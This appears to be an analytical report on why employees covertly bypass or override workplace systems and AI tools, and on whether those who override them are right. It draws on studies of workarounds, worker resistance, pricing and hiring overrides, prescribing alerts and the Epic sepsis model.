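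Alter's theory is more useful as a list of things to ask about than as a way to predict what people will do. He revised it until it fitted the examples he had collected, and acknowledges that a stronger test would need new ones. He also found no accounts of people who considered a workaround and decided against it, so it is hard to say why some people go ahead and others don't. Ejnefjäll and Ågerfalk (2019), in *Conceptualizing Workarounds*, add that researchers have used the word "workaround" for different phenomena, and that this casts doubt on some of the theory built on it.

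### How hidden bypassing makes a harmful system look safe

Workarounds can also hide the faults that cause them. Alter cites Gasser (1986), who described engineers whose software gave wrong answers for pipes carrying hot fluids. The engineers knew this from experience, so they entered the pipes as cold and got the right answers. A manager who checked only the results would have thought the software was sound, but a new engineer who entered the pipes correctly would have got wrong answers.

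Covert non-use can hide how much a tool raises an organisation's error rate. Suppose that staff make errors in 2% of tasks, and that a new required tool raises this to 4%. Staff notice that the tool causes trouble and secretly do 75% of tasks the old way. Out of 10,000 tasks, the 7,500 done the old way produce 150 errors and the 2,500 done with the tool produce 100, so the organisation observes an error rate of 2.5%. Managers who believe that everybody is using the tool will think it has added half a percentage point to the error rate, when its real effect is two points. If they then discover the non-use and enforce the rule, the error rate will rise to 4%.

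They might not notice the half-point rise in the error rate. In 1,000 tasks, the expected number of errors would rise from 20 to 25, and chance alone often moves such a count by four or five. If everybody had used the tool, there would have been about 40 errors, which would be hard to overlook.

The benefit of a good tool disappears in the same way:

| Effect of the tool | Error rate before | If staff always use it | If staff secretly bypass it in 75% of tasks |
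|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Beneficial | 2% | 1% | 1.75% |

An employer who saw errors fall only from 2% to 1.75% might reasonably stop paying for a tool that could have halved them. If *p* is the old error rate, *q* the rate with the tool and *b* the share of tasks in which people bypass it, the observed rate is *p* + (1 − *b*)(*q* − *p*). The observed change is the true change multiplied by the share of tasks in which people use the tool. Managers who knew that share could correct for it. If people used the tool in a quarter of tasks, for example, the observed drop of 0.25 points would imply a true drop of one point. If the bypassing is covert, though, managers will assume that the share is 100% and mistake the observed change for the true one.

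All this assumes that bypassed tasks keep the old error rate, and that the tool would do as badly on them as on other tasks. Staff may instead bypass the tool on the tasks it handles worst, in which case enforcing its use would push errors above 4%. A bypass can also be more dangerous than the old method. A nurse who used to read the name on the wristband may stop once there is a scanner, and if she then scans a copy of the wristband in the corridor, nobody has checked the patient. If bypassed tasks go wrong 5% of the time, the organisation observes an error rate of 4.75%, and enforcing the tool lowers it to 4%. Managers would conclude that enforcement worked, and might never learn that the rate was 2% before they bought the tool.

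Real figures sometimes come close to the simple version. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning*, a 2021 hospital study, reports that the probability of an error in giving a drug fell from 19.5% to 15.8% after the hospital introduced scanning and automated dispensing. The probability was 13.0% for drugs that nurses scanned and still 19.5% for those they did not. If scanning caused the whole difference, scanning every drug could have lowered the probability by 6.5 points rather than 3.7. But the study had no control group, and, as in the Dutch data, the same lapse may explain both a forgotten dose and a missing scan. The researchers could make the comparison only because they knew which drugs the nurses had scanned, and it would have been less clear if nurses had scanned copied barcodes.

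### Why workarounds are still hazardous

A bypass can be informative about the system and still be unsafe. Koppel and colleagues linked each of their 15 workarounds to possible medication errors. Dutch nurses had three times the odds of an error when they used a workaround, which is at least consistent with that list. In one of the Pennsylvania cases, a nurse took the wrong number of methadone tablets from a cabinet, scanned one and typed in the prescribed dose, so the record looked correct even though the patient got the wrong amount. Scanners also prevent errors. Over a year at the four East Coast hospitals, 23,828 alerts about a mismatched drug or patient apparently led staff to change what they were doing. Nurses who avoid the scan lose that protection, even if they have a good reason for avoiding it.

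Koppel and colleagues did not measure harm, so they could not rank the workarounds by danger. They also could not match each workaround to a single fault. They linked one workaround, giving a drug without scanning it, to 19 of the 31 causes. A hospital that learns that nurses are skipping the scan knows that something is probably wrong, but someone still has to go to the ward to find out what.

Concealment makes it harder to learn from workarounds. Koppel and colleagues describe the ones they found as "neither rare nor secret", because staff often reported them and committees discussed them. The software recorded some of them as proper use, but many people who worked there knew they weren't. If an office worker ignores a chatbot's answers and only she knows it, her employer can't learn from what she does.

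Even a bypass that managers know about may show that a tool fits the workplace poorly without showing whether it is accurate. A scanner that matches barcodes perfectly is still useless in a room that its cart can't enter. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, likewise reports that when clinical AI fails, the cause is often the setting and not the algorithm. Hospitals sometimes abandon technically sound tools because correct predictions arrive too late or go to someone who can't act on them. The review also mentions clinicians who resist even accurate tools that seem to encroach on their judgment. Making those tools easier to use would do little to change their minds.

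## The case for treating it as a conflict over work and control

Some clinicians resist accurate tools, which weakens the case for reading covert non-use as a sign of faults. Sociologists and labour researchers think such cases are common. A required system can move decisions from one office to another, show managers how fast each person works, or record enough of an employee's knowledge to make them dispensable. People who lose by these changes have a reason to avoid the system even if it works well. An engineer who studied their behaviour would learn who had lost control of the work, but little about where the system makes mistakes.

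### Everyday resistance

The political scientist James Scott explained why people who object to a rule often pretend to follow it. According to the introduction to *Interview with James C Scott* (2020), he proposed the term "everyday resistance" in 1985 for resistance that is quiet, dispersed and disguised, unlike a riot or a rebellion. In his 1989 essay *Everyday Forms Of Resistance*, Scott lists foot-dragging, feigned ignorance and false compliance among its techniques. He thinks people with little power often choose them for tactical reasons. For example, peasants who quietly settle on state land a few at a time may end up with the same land they would have won by openly invading it, without having to face soldiers.

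His closest parallel to covert non-use is the way Malaysian rice farmers evaded an Islamic tithe of a tenth of their harvest. The tithe was local and voluntary until 1960, when the provincial authorities took it over and made farmers register their land and yields. Some farmers didn't register. Others under-reported their land, delivered less than even their false figures required, or handed over damp rice mixed with straw and stones. In a local sample, the authorities received less than a fifth of what the law required, or under 2% of the harvest. Nobody rioted or even sent a petition. Padding a sack of rice with stones is much like repeating questions to fill a query quota, because both can produce the required number while providing little of what the authority wanted.

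Scott argues that the farmers were doing more than saving grain, since most of them still gave tithe gifts to poor relatives, neighbours and religious teachers. They objected that landlords and businessmen paid nothing, and that no grain ever came back to the village for poor relief. An employer would be wrong to take this kind of behaviour for laziness.

Unlike these farmers, office workers can resign or complain to a union, and they have agreed to take instructions in return for pay. Scott's definition also depends on what people intend, which he admits is a "nettlesome issue". People who want to escape notice leave little evidence of their motives, so a researcher who expects resistance could see it in an employee who forgot to open the program.

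### Who gains and who loses

Markus argued that people resist an information system if they would lose power by using it as designed, and accept it if they would gain power. In her account, controlling who can see the data matters more than being able to see it oneself. She tested this on two systems, neither involving AI, at large manufacturing firms in the 1970s.

The first was an accounting system at a chemical and energy company. Accountants in each division had kept their own records and sent summaries to head office, which gave them a chance to explain away anything unusual. The new system put every transaction into one database that head office could search. As Markus predicted, this delighted the head-office accountants but not the divisional ones. One division kept using its old ledgers alongside the new system for two years, although this doubled the work of recording data, and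 stopped only when somebody took the ledgers away.

The second system was meant to track stock at two plants. One of them, Athens, made parts for the other and scrapped about 40% of what it produced. The system would have let Athens's customer and its new divisional headquarters see how far behind schedule the plant was. Athens entered data merely to comply and kept running the plant from its old system. It was supposed to update the new system every night, but did so weekly at best and left out corrections. Headquarters made decisions from the reports for a while before noticing that the data were bad.

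Both systems also had technical faults, so Markus looked at what happened after engineers had repaired them. The accounting system had often been down, and it could take a week to report a mistyped account. Engineers had fixed most of these problems by March 1978, but divisional accountants were still resisting the system a year later. Staff at Athens had complained that the stock system lacked a report they needed, but they still didn't use the system after headquarters added it.

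This is good evidence that the listed faults were not the whole explanation, but it doesn't establish that power was. The divisional accountants also complained that to get a profit report they would have to enter every transaction under one of about a thousand product codes. Their old system produced the report with no extra work. The repairs Markus lists did not address this complaint. Athens is also an awkward case for her. Its staff began using the system in 1979, when business picked up and they had too many products to schedule in their heads. Markus says that the system now gave them power because it helped them cope with uncertainty, but a simpler explanation is that it had become useful. She calls her two cases "little more than suggestive".

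### Police officers and judges

In more recent fieldwork, *Algorithms in practice* (Christin, 2017) compared web journalists with legal professionals in public agencies that used predictive software. It found a gap in both settings between what algorithms were supposed to do and what they did. Both groups limited the effect of algorithms on their daily work by dragging their feet, gaming the algorithms and openly criticizing them.

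*Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes research by Sarah Brayne, who observed Los Angeles police officers using the crime-prediction program PredPol, and by Christin, who observed judges and prosecutors using a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Both groups felt that managers could use the software to monitor their performance and narrow their discretion. Some dragged their feet, and some manipulated the data to make the system useless. Brayne and Christin found the strongest resistance where a tool had also come to be used to supervise staff. This fits the conflict explanation well, because a tool's accuracy does not change when managers also use it for supervision.

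Pruss's own study fits this explanation less well. In 2020, Pennsylvania told its criminal courts to start consulting a tool that estimates the risk that an offender will be convicted again within three years of leaving prison. The tool adds up points for age, gender, previous convictions and other factors. If the risk is low or high, the judge sees only the words "Additional Information" on a form, which is a suggestion to order a background report on the offender. The judge is free to ignore the suggestion. Pruss interviewed 15 judges in five counties, three probation officers, and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission, which built the tool. Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could remember it ever affecting a decision to order a report.

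Judges' most common reason for not using the tool was that it didn't help them. They had settled habits about when to order reports, and in many counties the reports contained only what a judge could learn by talking to the defendant. Many judges also didn't know where on the form to look, and one phoned a supervisor during the interview to check that the tool existed. Concerns about control came up later and less often. About half the judges worried that a formula would ignore the defendant's humanity, and some mentioned racial bias or thought their own experience was better. Nine volunteered that judges don't like being told what to do, but none of them thought this applied to themselves.

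Pruss concludes that fear of losing skills or being monitored can't fully explain the judges' behaviour. Most of them complied with sentencing guidelines, which limit their discretion far more, and a small majority supported risk tools at some stage of the process. Four strongly advocated such tools, but only one of them regularly consulted the tool in the study. The sample was small, and only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part. But those who did were probably more interested in the tool than most judges, so actual use may be even lower.

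The conflict over control took place before the judges saw the tool. Between 2017 and 2019, the commission received more than 100 public submissions, most of them hostile, and responded by removing the most controversial features, including the display of the risk score. The revised tool offended fewer people but gave judges almost no information. A researcher who interviewed only the judges might have blamed their indifference on bad design and missed the political dispute that led to that design.

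### Warehouse workers

Warehouse workers have much less power than judges, and software monitors them almost continuously. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports a two-year study of Amazon warehouses. Cheon followed three online communities of workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 American states. The workers have to scan barcodes on items, shelves and their own badges. The system uses these scans to calculate how many items each person handles per hour and how long they have been inactive. Workers who fall behind can lose their jobs.

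The workers described "tricks" for meeting the system's requirements while working differently. Someone collecting items could print the shelf and item barcodes and scan them in one place instead of walking to each shelf. A worker storing ten copies of a book could scan one copy ten times and then shelve the pile. Someone going to the toilet could ask a neighbour to scan an item at their station while they were away. The printed barcodes are similar to the nurses' copied wristbands, but the nurses were mostly getting round an obstacle to giving a drug, whereas the warehouse workers wanted a better score or a few minutes' rest.

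Cheon and Erickson compare the tricks to the "work games" that the sociologist Michael Burawoy observed in a factory in the 1970s. Workers there enjoyed beating their quotas, so they produced more for the employer without anyone forcing them. With most of the tricks, Amazon workers similarly evade the software but accept its target, and Cheon and Erickson found little collective action. This makes the tricks harder to call resistance, because workers who use them are still trying to reach the required rate.

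The study can't be used to estimate how common the tricks are, because it recruited people from forums where workers exchange such tips. It also doesn't support a purely political explanation. Nearly all the interviewees said that the system often recorded their work wrongly. A stopped conveyor belt could lower a worker's figures, and the hourly rate didn't allow for heavy items. Some of the tricks could also create new errors. For example, the one with the books makes the stock record wrong if the worker has miscounted.

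### An experiment on being watched

Fieldwork can't easily separate dislike of being watched from dislike of the tool, because monitoring and the tool usually arrive together. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, separated them in an experiment that hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to categorise images. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their answer. A human-resources evaluator would review their results, and 30% of the workers would get an offer to repeat the job at double the pay. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

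Workers switched in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator could not see their reliance on the AI, and in 26.2% when the evaluator could. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4% when their reliance was visible. Almog had told everyone that the evaluator had been instructed to judge them on expected accuracy in the same AI-assisted task, so they were harming their own chances. Almog also let workers choose a trait for their public feedback to emphasise. They were more than twice as likely to choose confidence in their own judgment if the feedback was going to reveal their AI use. They seem to have feared that following the AI made them look unsure of themselves.

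The fear was realistic. When Almog later asked some of the same workers to rate others, they penalised three extra switches to the AI's answer slightly more than one wrong answer. In another version of the experiment, he told workers that the evaluator knew they all had strong track records, but they still relied on the AI less than workers whose reliance was private.

This is the best evidence that people may reject good advice for reasons unrelated to its quality, because workers were randomly assigned to groups and the AI was the same in each. But the effect was modest, about a seventh of the switches, and using the AI was optional. If an employer requires AI use, being watched may well have the opposite effect and lead people to exaggerate their use. The experiment also concerned reliance that everyone knew the evaluator could see, so it does not measure concealment.

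### What the surveys count

Three surveys of office workers seem to show that avoidance and pretence are now widespread. Firms with a commercial interest commissioned all three, and the headline figures cover several kinds of behaviour.

According to TechRadar's *You may lose your job to an engineer who uses AI*, one in six American workers surveyed by Howdy.com said they lie about using AI to meet expectations. Howdy.com recruits technology staff, so it benefits if employers worry that their own staff lack AI skills. TechRadar gives neither the sample size nor the wording of the question, so the figure may include both workers who exaggerated once in a meeting and workers who have faked AI use for months. A quarter of the workers whose employers expected them to use AI had received no training in it. Some of them may have lied to hide that they didn't know how to use it, rather than as a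 protest or because they thought the tool was bad.

*White-collar workers are quietly rebelling against AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports on a WalkMe survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries. The survey found that 54% of workers had bypassed their company's AI tools in the past 30 days and done the work by hand, and that another 33% had not used AI at all. The headline presents these figures as 80% who "outright refuse adoption mandates". WalkMe, a subsidiary of the software company SAP, sells software that helps employees use other software, so it benefits when employers think adoption is going badly.

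The figures don't support that headline. A person who used AI every day but did one task by hand would count toward the 54%. Neither figure shows whether an employer had required the tool or whether anyone had hidden the bypass. WalkMe's own report says that the 33% are not resisting AI but have not been reached. The two groups also add up to 87%, not 80%.

Lichtenberg suggests that workers avoid AI because they fear what will happen if it works too well. WalkMe's other findings suggest that bad tools are at least as much of a reason. Only 21% of workers in the same survey thought they had adequate tools, while 88% of executives thought their employees did. Lichtenberg's *Workers are lying less about AI* (August 2026) described another WalkMe survey, of 2,037 working American adults, half of whom said they had spent longer trying to get AI to do a task than it would have taken by hand. For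 them, going back to the old method could simply have saved time. The share who admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting had fallen from 45.2% to 28.3% in a year, although that is different from pretending to use it.

The strongest claim comes from the survey by Writer, which sells AI agents, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Angelo reports that 29% of employees, and 44% of the youngest group, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The survey covered 2,400 people in the United States, Britain and elsewhere in Europe, half of them executives. But its definition of sabotage includes using unapproved AI tools and entering company information into public ones. An employee who pastes a contract into a public chatbot because the company's chatbot is worse may have broken a security rule, but she is hardly resisting AI. The survey groups her with employees who deliberately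 produce bad work to discredit the technology.

The reasons people gave are more informative. Of those who admitted to sabotage, 30% cited fear of losing their jobs, 28% security risks, 26% a loss of creativity or value in the company, and 26% a badly executed strategy. People could evidently give more than one reason, since these add up to 110%. Because 29% of employees admitted to sabotage, those who also cited fear for their job make up about 9% of all employees. That is still a lot of people, but far fewer than the headline suggests, and almost as many cited security risks.

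### When a grievance about control is also a safety claim

People can have a selfish reason for saying something true. One of the judges in Pennsylvania refused to keep a defendant in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so." The judge seemed to be defending his or her authority, but was also making a claim that anyone could check. A background report can take 60 days or more, and the tool recommended one even for low-risk defendants, who often face only short sentences. Following the advice could have kept some of them in jail longer. The Malaysian farmers also complained about irregular weighing as well as unfairness, and an inspector could have tested the scales without deciding whether the tithe was just.

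A complaint about losing control is most likely to include a safety claim when people use that control to prevent errors. The production controllers at Athens wanted more staff and more say in how the plant managed its stock. They pointed out that the other plant employed people to walk round and check the records, and that the figures were unreliable without them. More staff would have raised the controllers' standing and also corrected the data. Almog's freelancers, by contrast, were protecting their reputations, and ignoring the AI would not have made them or anyone else safer.

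An outsider can try to separate the motives by changing one thing at a time:

| Change | If people avoid the system because it makes mistakes | If they avoid it because it costs them control |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers repair the fault that people complain about | Use rises | Use stays low |
| Managers stop seeing who uses the system | Use hardly changes | Use changes |
| The system becomes good enough to replace some of the staff | Use rises | Use may fall |

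The last row matters more as AI improves. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, told Lichtenberg that employees who teach an AI system what they know may be helping a manager cut a team from ten people to three. If so, employees could try hardest to avoid the best tools, and an employer who judged tools by how much employees avoided them would rank the best ones lowest.

None of these tests is conclusive. People may keep avoiding a repaired system out of habit, or because the engineers repaired the wrong thing. Many people will have both motives, like the warehouse workers who wanted longer breaks and whose scanners logged them out without warning. Checking the claim is therefore safer than guessing at the motive. An outsider can ask which cases the system gets wrong, then have someone with no stake in the dispute examine a sample of them.

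Even a confirmed fault can be misleading if avoidance helped cause it. The controllers at Athens said the new system's production plan was meaningless because the stock figures were wrong. The figures were wrong, partly because the plant had not kept them up to date for years. An auditor who compared the database with the shelves would have agreed with the controllers. To see that the software was only partly to blame, the auditor would also have needed to find out who had updated the records and when.

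## Are the people who bypass a system right about it?

The controllers at Athens were right that the stock figures were wrong, but this doesn't show that the plant did better by ignoring the system. That would require comparing the plant's actual results with those it would have had by following the system, which nobody could observe. Some researchers address this problem by randomly choosing whose decision takes effect. Others use an accidental fault or ask experts to review old decisions. Most of the systems studied in these ways are statistical models or fixed rules, and people overrode them openly.

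People who bypass a system may do better than it when they have information it lacks, and worse when they replace its calculation with a general impression. This explanation fits much of the evidence, but not all.

### When people have information the system lacks

Some mistakes are so obvious that anyone should override them. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca mention in *Believing in Analytics* that pricing software that tracked competitors ended up listing a textbook at $23 million. Usually, though, people can't see at a glance that a system is wrong.

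In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline workers a tool to help them decide which calls to investigate. The tool shows a score from 1 to 20, based on two statistical models. One predicts whether the county will place a child outside the home, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives for any child in the case. If the placement score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

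The tool's database queries sometimes wrongly returned zeros for parts of a family's history, so some of the scores on the workers' screens were wrong, though usually not by much. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Its data covered 11,802 calls from 2015 to 2017, including the period before the tool was introduced.

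The workers made up for many of the errors. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of the cases in which the correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. The investigators' later decisions support these choices. They opened a child-welfare case for more than half of the families they visited whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families in the same range.

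Workers were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. Some of these mistakes may have been harmless, since a family scored 18 instead of 17 might still have needed a visit. Below the highest range of scores, workers treated overestimated cases much like correctly scored ones.

The workers paid at least some attention to the tool. They investigated about 45% of all calls both before and after it arrived, but among cases with a correct placement score of 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

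It is less clear that the workers noticed the errors. A worker who read a family's record and ignored the score would also have investigated more of the underestimated families, because the record contained the history that the tool had missed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that workers could still open these records and had learned to do the job without a score. They don't know whether people hired after 2016 would do as well. The comparison treats the model's corrected score as the right answer, so it tests whether workers can make up for missing data, not whether they can outperform the model when it has the right data.

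Retail experiments come closer to testing that. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) studied a car-parts retailer whose software recommended which products to remove from which stores. For each of about 4,400 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of stores and let its merchants decide in the rest. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. The losses came from mature and declining products.

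The information explanation would predict this. A new part has a short sales history, so the software has little data, while a merchant may know that a popular car is reaching the age at which the part wears out. For a part that has sold steadily for ten years, the sales history probably contains most of what the merchant knows.

### Why better information can still make a forecast worse

The same pattern appeared in a later experiment at a spare-parts chain. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) let merchants change the demand forecasts that went into an inventory program, while the program still worked out how much stock to hold. This time, overall profit was 4.92% higher with the merchants' changes than without them.

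The experiment covered 24 merchants and 17,476 products, only 521 of which were growing. For growing products, the merchants' changes cut the average squared forecast error from 5.98 to 2.35, on a scale that adjusts for the number of stores. For established products, the error hardly changed, from 2.26 to 2.25.

Changing an input may be safer than overriding a result, because the merchant supplies a fact and the program still does the calculation. The engineers who entered hot pipes as cold also relied on the program for the part it did well. But the two retail experiments also differed in other ways, so they can't establish that changing an input rather than overriding a result is why one gained and the other lost.

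Merchants can make a forecast worse even when they know something useful. Kesavan and colleagues explain this with a short calculation. Let ε be the program's error and η the merchant's adjustment, so that the error after the adjustment is ε + η. Its variance, which measures how widely the errors scatter, is

var(ε + η) = var(ε) + var(η) + 2 cov(ε, η).

The second term is the scatter the merchant adds. The third is negative if the merchant tends to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The adjustment therefore reduces the scatter only if cov(ε, η) is below −½ var(η). In the experiment, the merchants added 2,361 units of variance but removed 4,130, a net reduction of about 1,770.

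A person can be right that a system is wrong and still do harm by correcting it too much, and abandoning the system's answer altogether is often the largest correction available. Suppose a merchant's adjustments to a program's forecasts are as large on average as the program's errors, and have a correlation of −0.4 with them. The adjustments go in the right direction more often than not, but they raise the variance of the forecast error by 20% compared with leaving the forecasts alone. If every adjustment were half as large, they would lower it by 15%.

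### When impressions do worse than a test

Hiring managers also have information that a test lacks, because they meet the candidates, yet the managers who rely most on that information tend to make worse hires. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for routine service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The test asked applicants about their technical skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work. A statistical formula then rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

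Hoffman and colleagues judged the hires mainly by how long they stayed. Half of the workers whose employment had ended had left within 99 days, even though the firms had paid for several weeks of training. Introducing the test lengthened employment by about a quarter. They then looked at 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after the test arrived, and counted an exception whenever a manager hired one applicant while a higher-rated one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points) hired people who left 6% to 7% sooner.

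The study was observational, so the managers who made many exceptions may have had worse applicants to choose from. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned the job down would appear to have overruled the test. The result held when Hoffman and colleagues used only months with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which makes this explanation less likely.

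They also compared individual candidates, using cases where a manager passed over a higher-rated applicant and then hired the same person in a later month. Green applicants passed over for red ones stayed about 14% longer than the red ones, and yellow applicants passed over for red ones stayed about 12% longer. Green applicants passed over for yellow ones stayed 4% longer, but that difference could be due to chance. Managers might have been sacrificing length of service for productivity, but there was no sign of this at the firms that recorded output per hour.

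The managers' extra information came from interviews and CVs, and they seem to have read too much into it. They generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn which impressions had been wrong. The workers on the child-welfare hotline, by contrast, could look up specific facts. The hiring study compares managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so it doesn't show that making none would have been better still. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that managers' judgment may be more useful in hiring for complex jobs.

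At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, managers who overrode a pricing algorithm had useful knowledge but a crude way of applying it. The algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country. Category managers, who follow fashion trends closely, can override it, but they choose one discount for all countries. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments that blocked some of these overrides at random. Three of the paper's four authors worked for Zalando.

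The first experiment, on 32,000 products in 12 countries, blocked only the overrides that Zalando's software expected to do badly, which raised profits. The second, on 650,000 products in eight countries, blocked overrides of every kind, which reduced revenue and had no significant effect on profit. But the effects of the overrides varied widely, and those that the software expected to do well did raise profits. If Zalando had looked only at the average, it might have concluded that the managers' judgment was worthless.

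Other forecasters have a similarly mixed record. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Goodwin and De Baets) analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six earlier studies. People's adjustments typically improved accuracy for just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward ones usually improved it, especially large ones. Planners may sometimes raise a forecast because they hope demand will be higher.

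### How often people override is a poor guide

The spare-parts experiment suggests that people don't override a system mainly when they are right, so a high override rate may not be evidence against the system. Merchants changed the forecasts for 82% of established high-margin products and 79% of established low-margin ones. The changes raised profit on the high-margin products but had no measurable effect on the low-margin ones.

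The fifth of products with the highest margins accounted for about 97% of the total gain, and the merchants' changes reduced profit on some low-margin products. Kesavan and colleagues attribute this difference to motivation, since merchants have more reason to think hard about products that bring in more money. Information doesn't obviously explain it, because merchants don't necessarily know more about products that earn more. So people who have useful information may also need a reason to use it carefully.

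Hospital prescribing alerts, mostly rule-based warnings that appear when a doctor orders a drug, show the same problem on a larger scale. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies published since 2000. Depending on the study, doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. The reviewers, usually pharmacists or physicians, compared the doctor's reason with the patient's record and published guidelines.

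The kind of alert matters more than the override rate. The table shows some of the results from one study in the review, in which Nanji and colleagues examined outpatient prescribing between 2009 and 2011. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that the reviewers did not judge appropriate.

| Alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
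|---|---|---|---|
| Patient may be allergic to the drug | 77% | 92% | 6 |
| Dose or drug may not suit the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | 69 |
| Drug may interact with another drug | 60% | 12% | 53 |
| Patient already takes the same drug | 29% | 82% | 5 |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that ranked its alerts by override rate might switch off both. The information explanation also fits the allergy alerts, since a common reason for overriding them was that the patient had already taken the drug without a reaction.

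Judgments about which overrides are appropriate also vary. Poly and colleagues list two studies of intensive care units, in 2016 and 2017, in which doctors overrode about 87% and 92% of drug-interaction alerts. Reviewers judged none of the overrides appropriate in the first study and 82% appropriate in the second. The alerts or patients may have differed, or the reviewers may have applied different standards. Reviewers within a study usually agreed closely with one another, but they might not have agreed with another hospital's reviewers.

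An appropriate override doesn't always mean the alert was wrong, either. "Will monitor" was one of the most common reasons for overriding, and a doctor who prescribes a risky combination and then monitors the patient is partly following the warning. Harm would be a better test, but only five of the 23 studies looked for it. All five reported more harmful drug effects when doctors overrode alerts inappropriately.

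### The Epic sepsis model

Sometimes outside tests show that people had good reason to distrust a system. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a statistical model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis and can alert staff. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the Epic model on 38,455 hospital stays. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, was 0.63. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would score 1. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 in which the patient had sepsis.

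The model therefore flagged 843 septic patients, or about one for every eight alerts. A doctor who ignored every alert would have been right about seven patients out of eight. This wouldn't justify ignoring them all if the eighth patient might die, but doctors had already recognised many of the septic patients themselves. Only 183 of the 843 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one of them.

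Epic had reported better results, partly because it defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition relied on billing codes and was not the one that mattered to patients. The model also based its predictions partly on antibiotic orders. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so some alerts may only have repeated what they suspected.

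Distrust was more justified in some hospitals than in others. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 study, Epic's sepsis model scored between 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, and 0.83 in earlier outside tests. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. A 2026 review of 22 studies, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools*, found that Epic's prediction models generally did worse in outside tests than in the company's own. The average for the sepsis model was 0.65, according to the trade publication TechTarget.

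Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

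The new version was better in all four systems. When it was right, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff first ordered a test or treatment for sepsis. Staff who ignore it therefore miss out on more than they did with the old version, although at least 74% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The figures also leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, those in which the patient met the definition within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet.

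Some of the second version's accuracy may still come from patients doctors already suspect of having sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it on 198,494 hospital visits without showing its scores to staff. The model scored 0.89 on the definition of sepsis Epic used to design it. Its score fell to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues made a similar check and found a much smaller drop, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

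These tests show that the first version deserved a good deal of distrust and that the second deserves less, but they didn't measure whether staff overrode the right alerts. In August 2025, 95 health care organisations were using the second version and more than 100 still had the first. Two nurses could therefore both ignore what they call the Epic sepsis alert, but the one using the first version would have much better reason to.

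### How better systems change the odds

As a system improves, a larger share of the overrides will be mistakes, even if its users are as perceptive as before. Suppose staff override 60% of a system's wrong recommendations and 10% of its right ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 recommendations as the system improves.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Justified overrides | Unjustified overrides | Share of overrides that are justified |
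|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 60% |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 24% |
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 6% |

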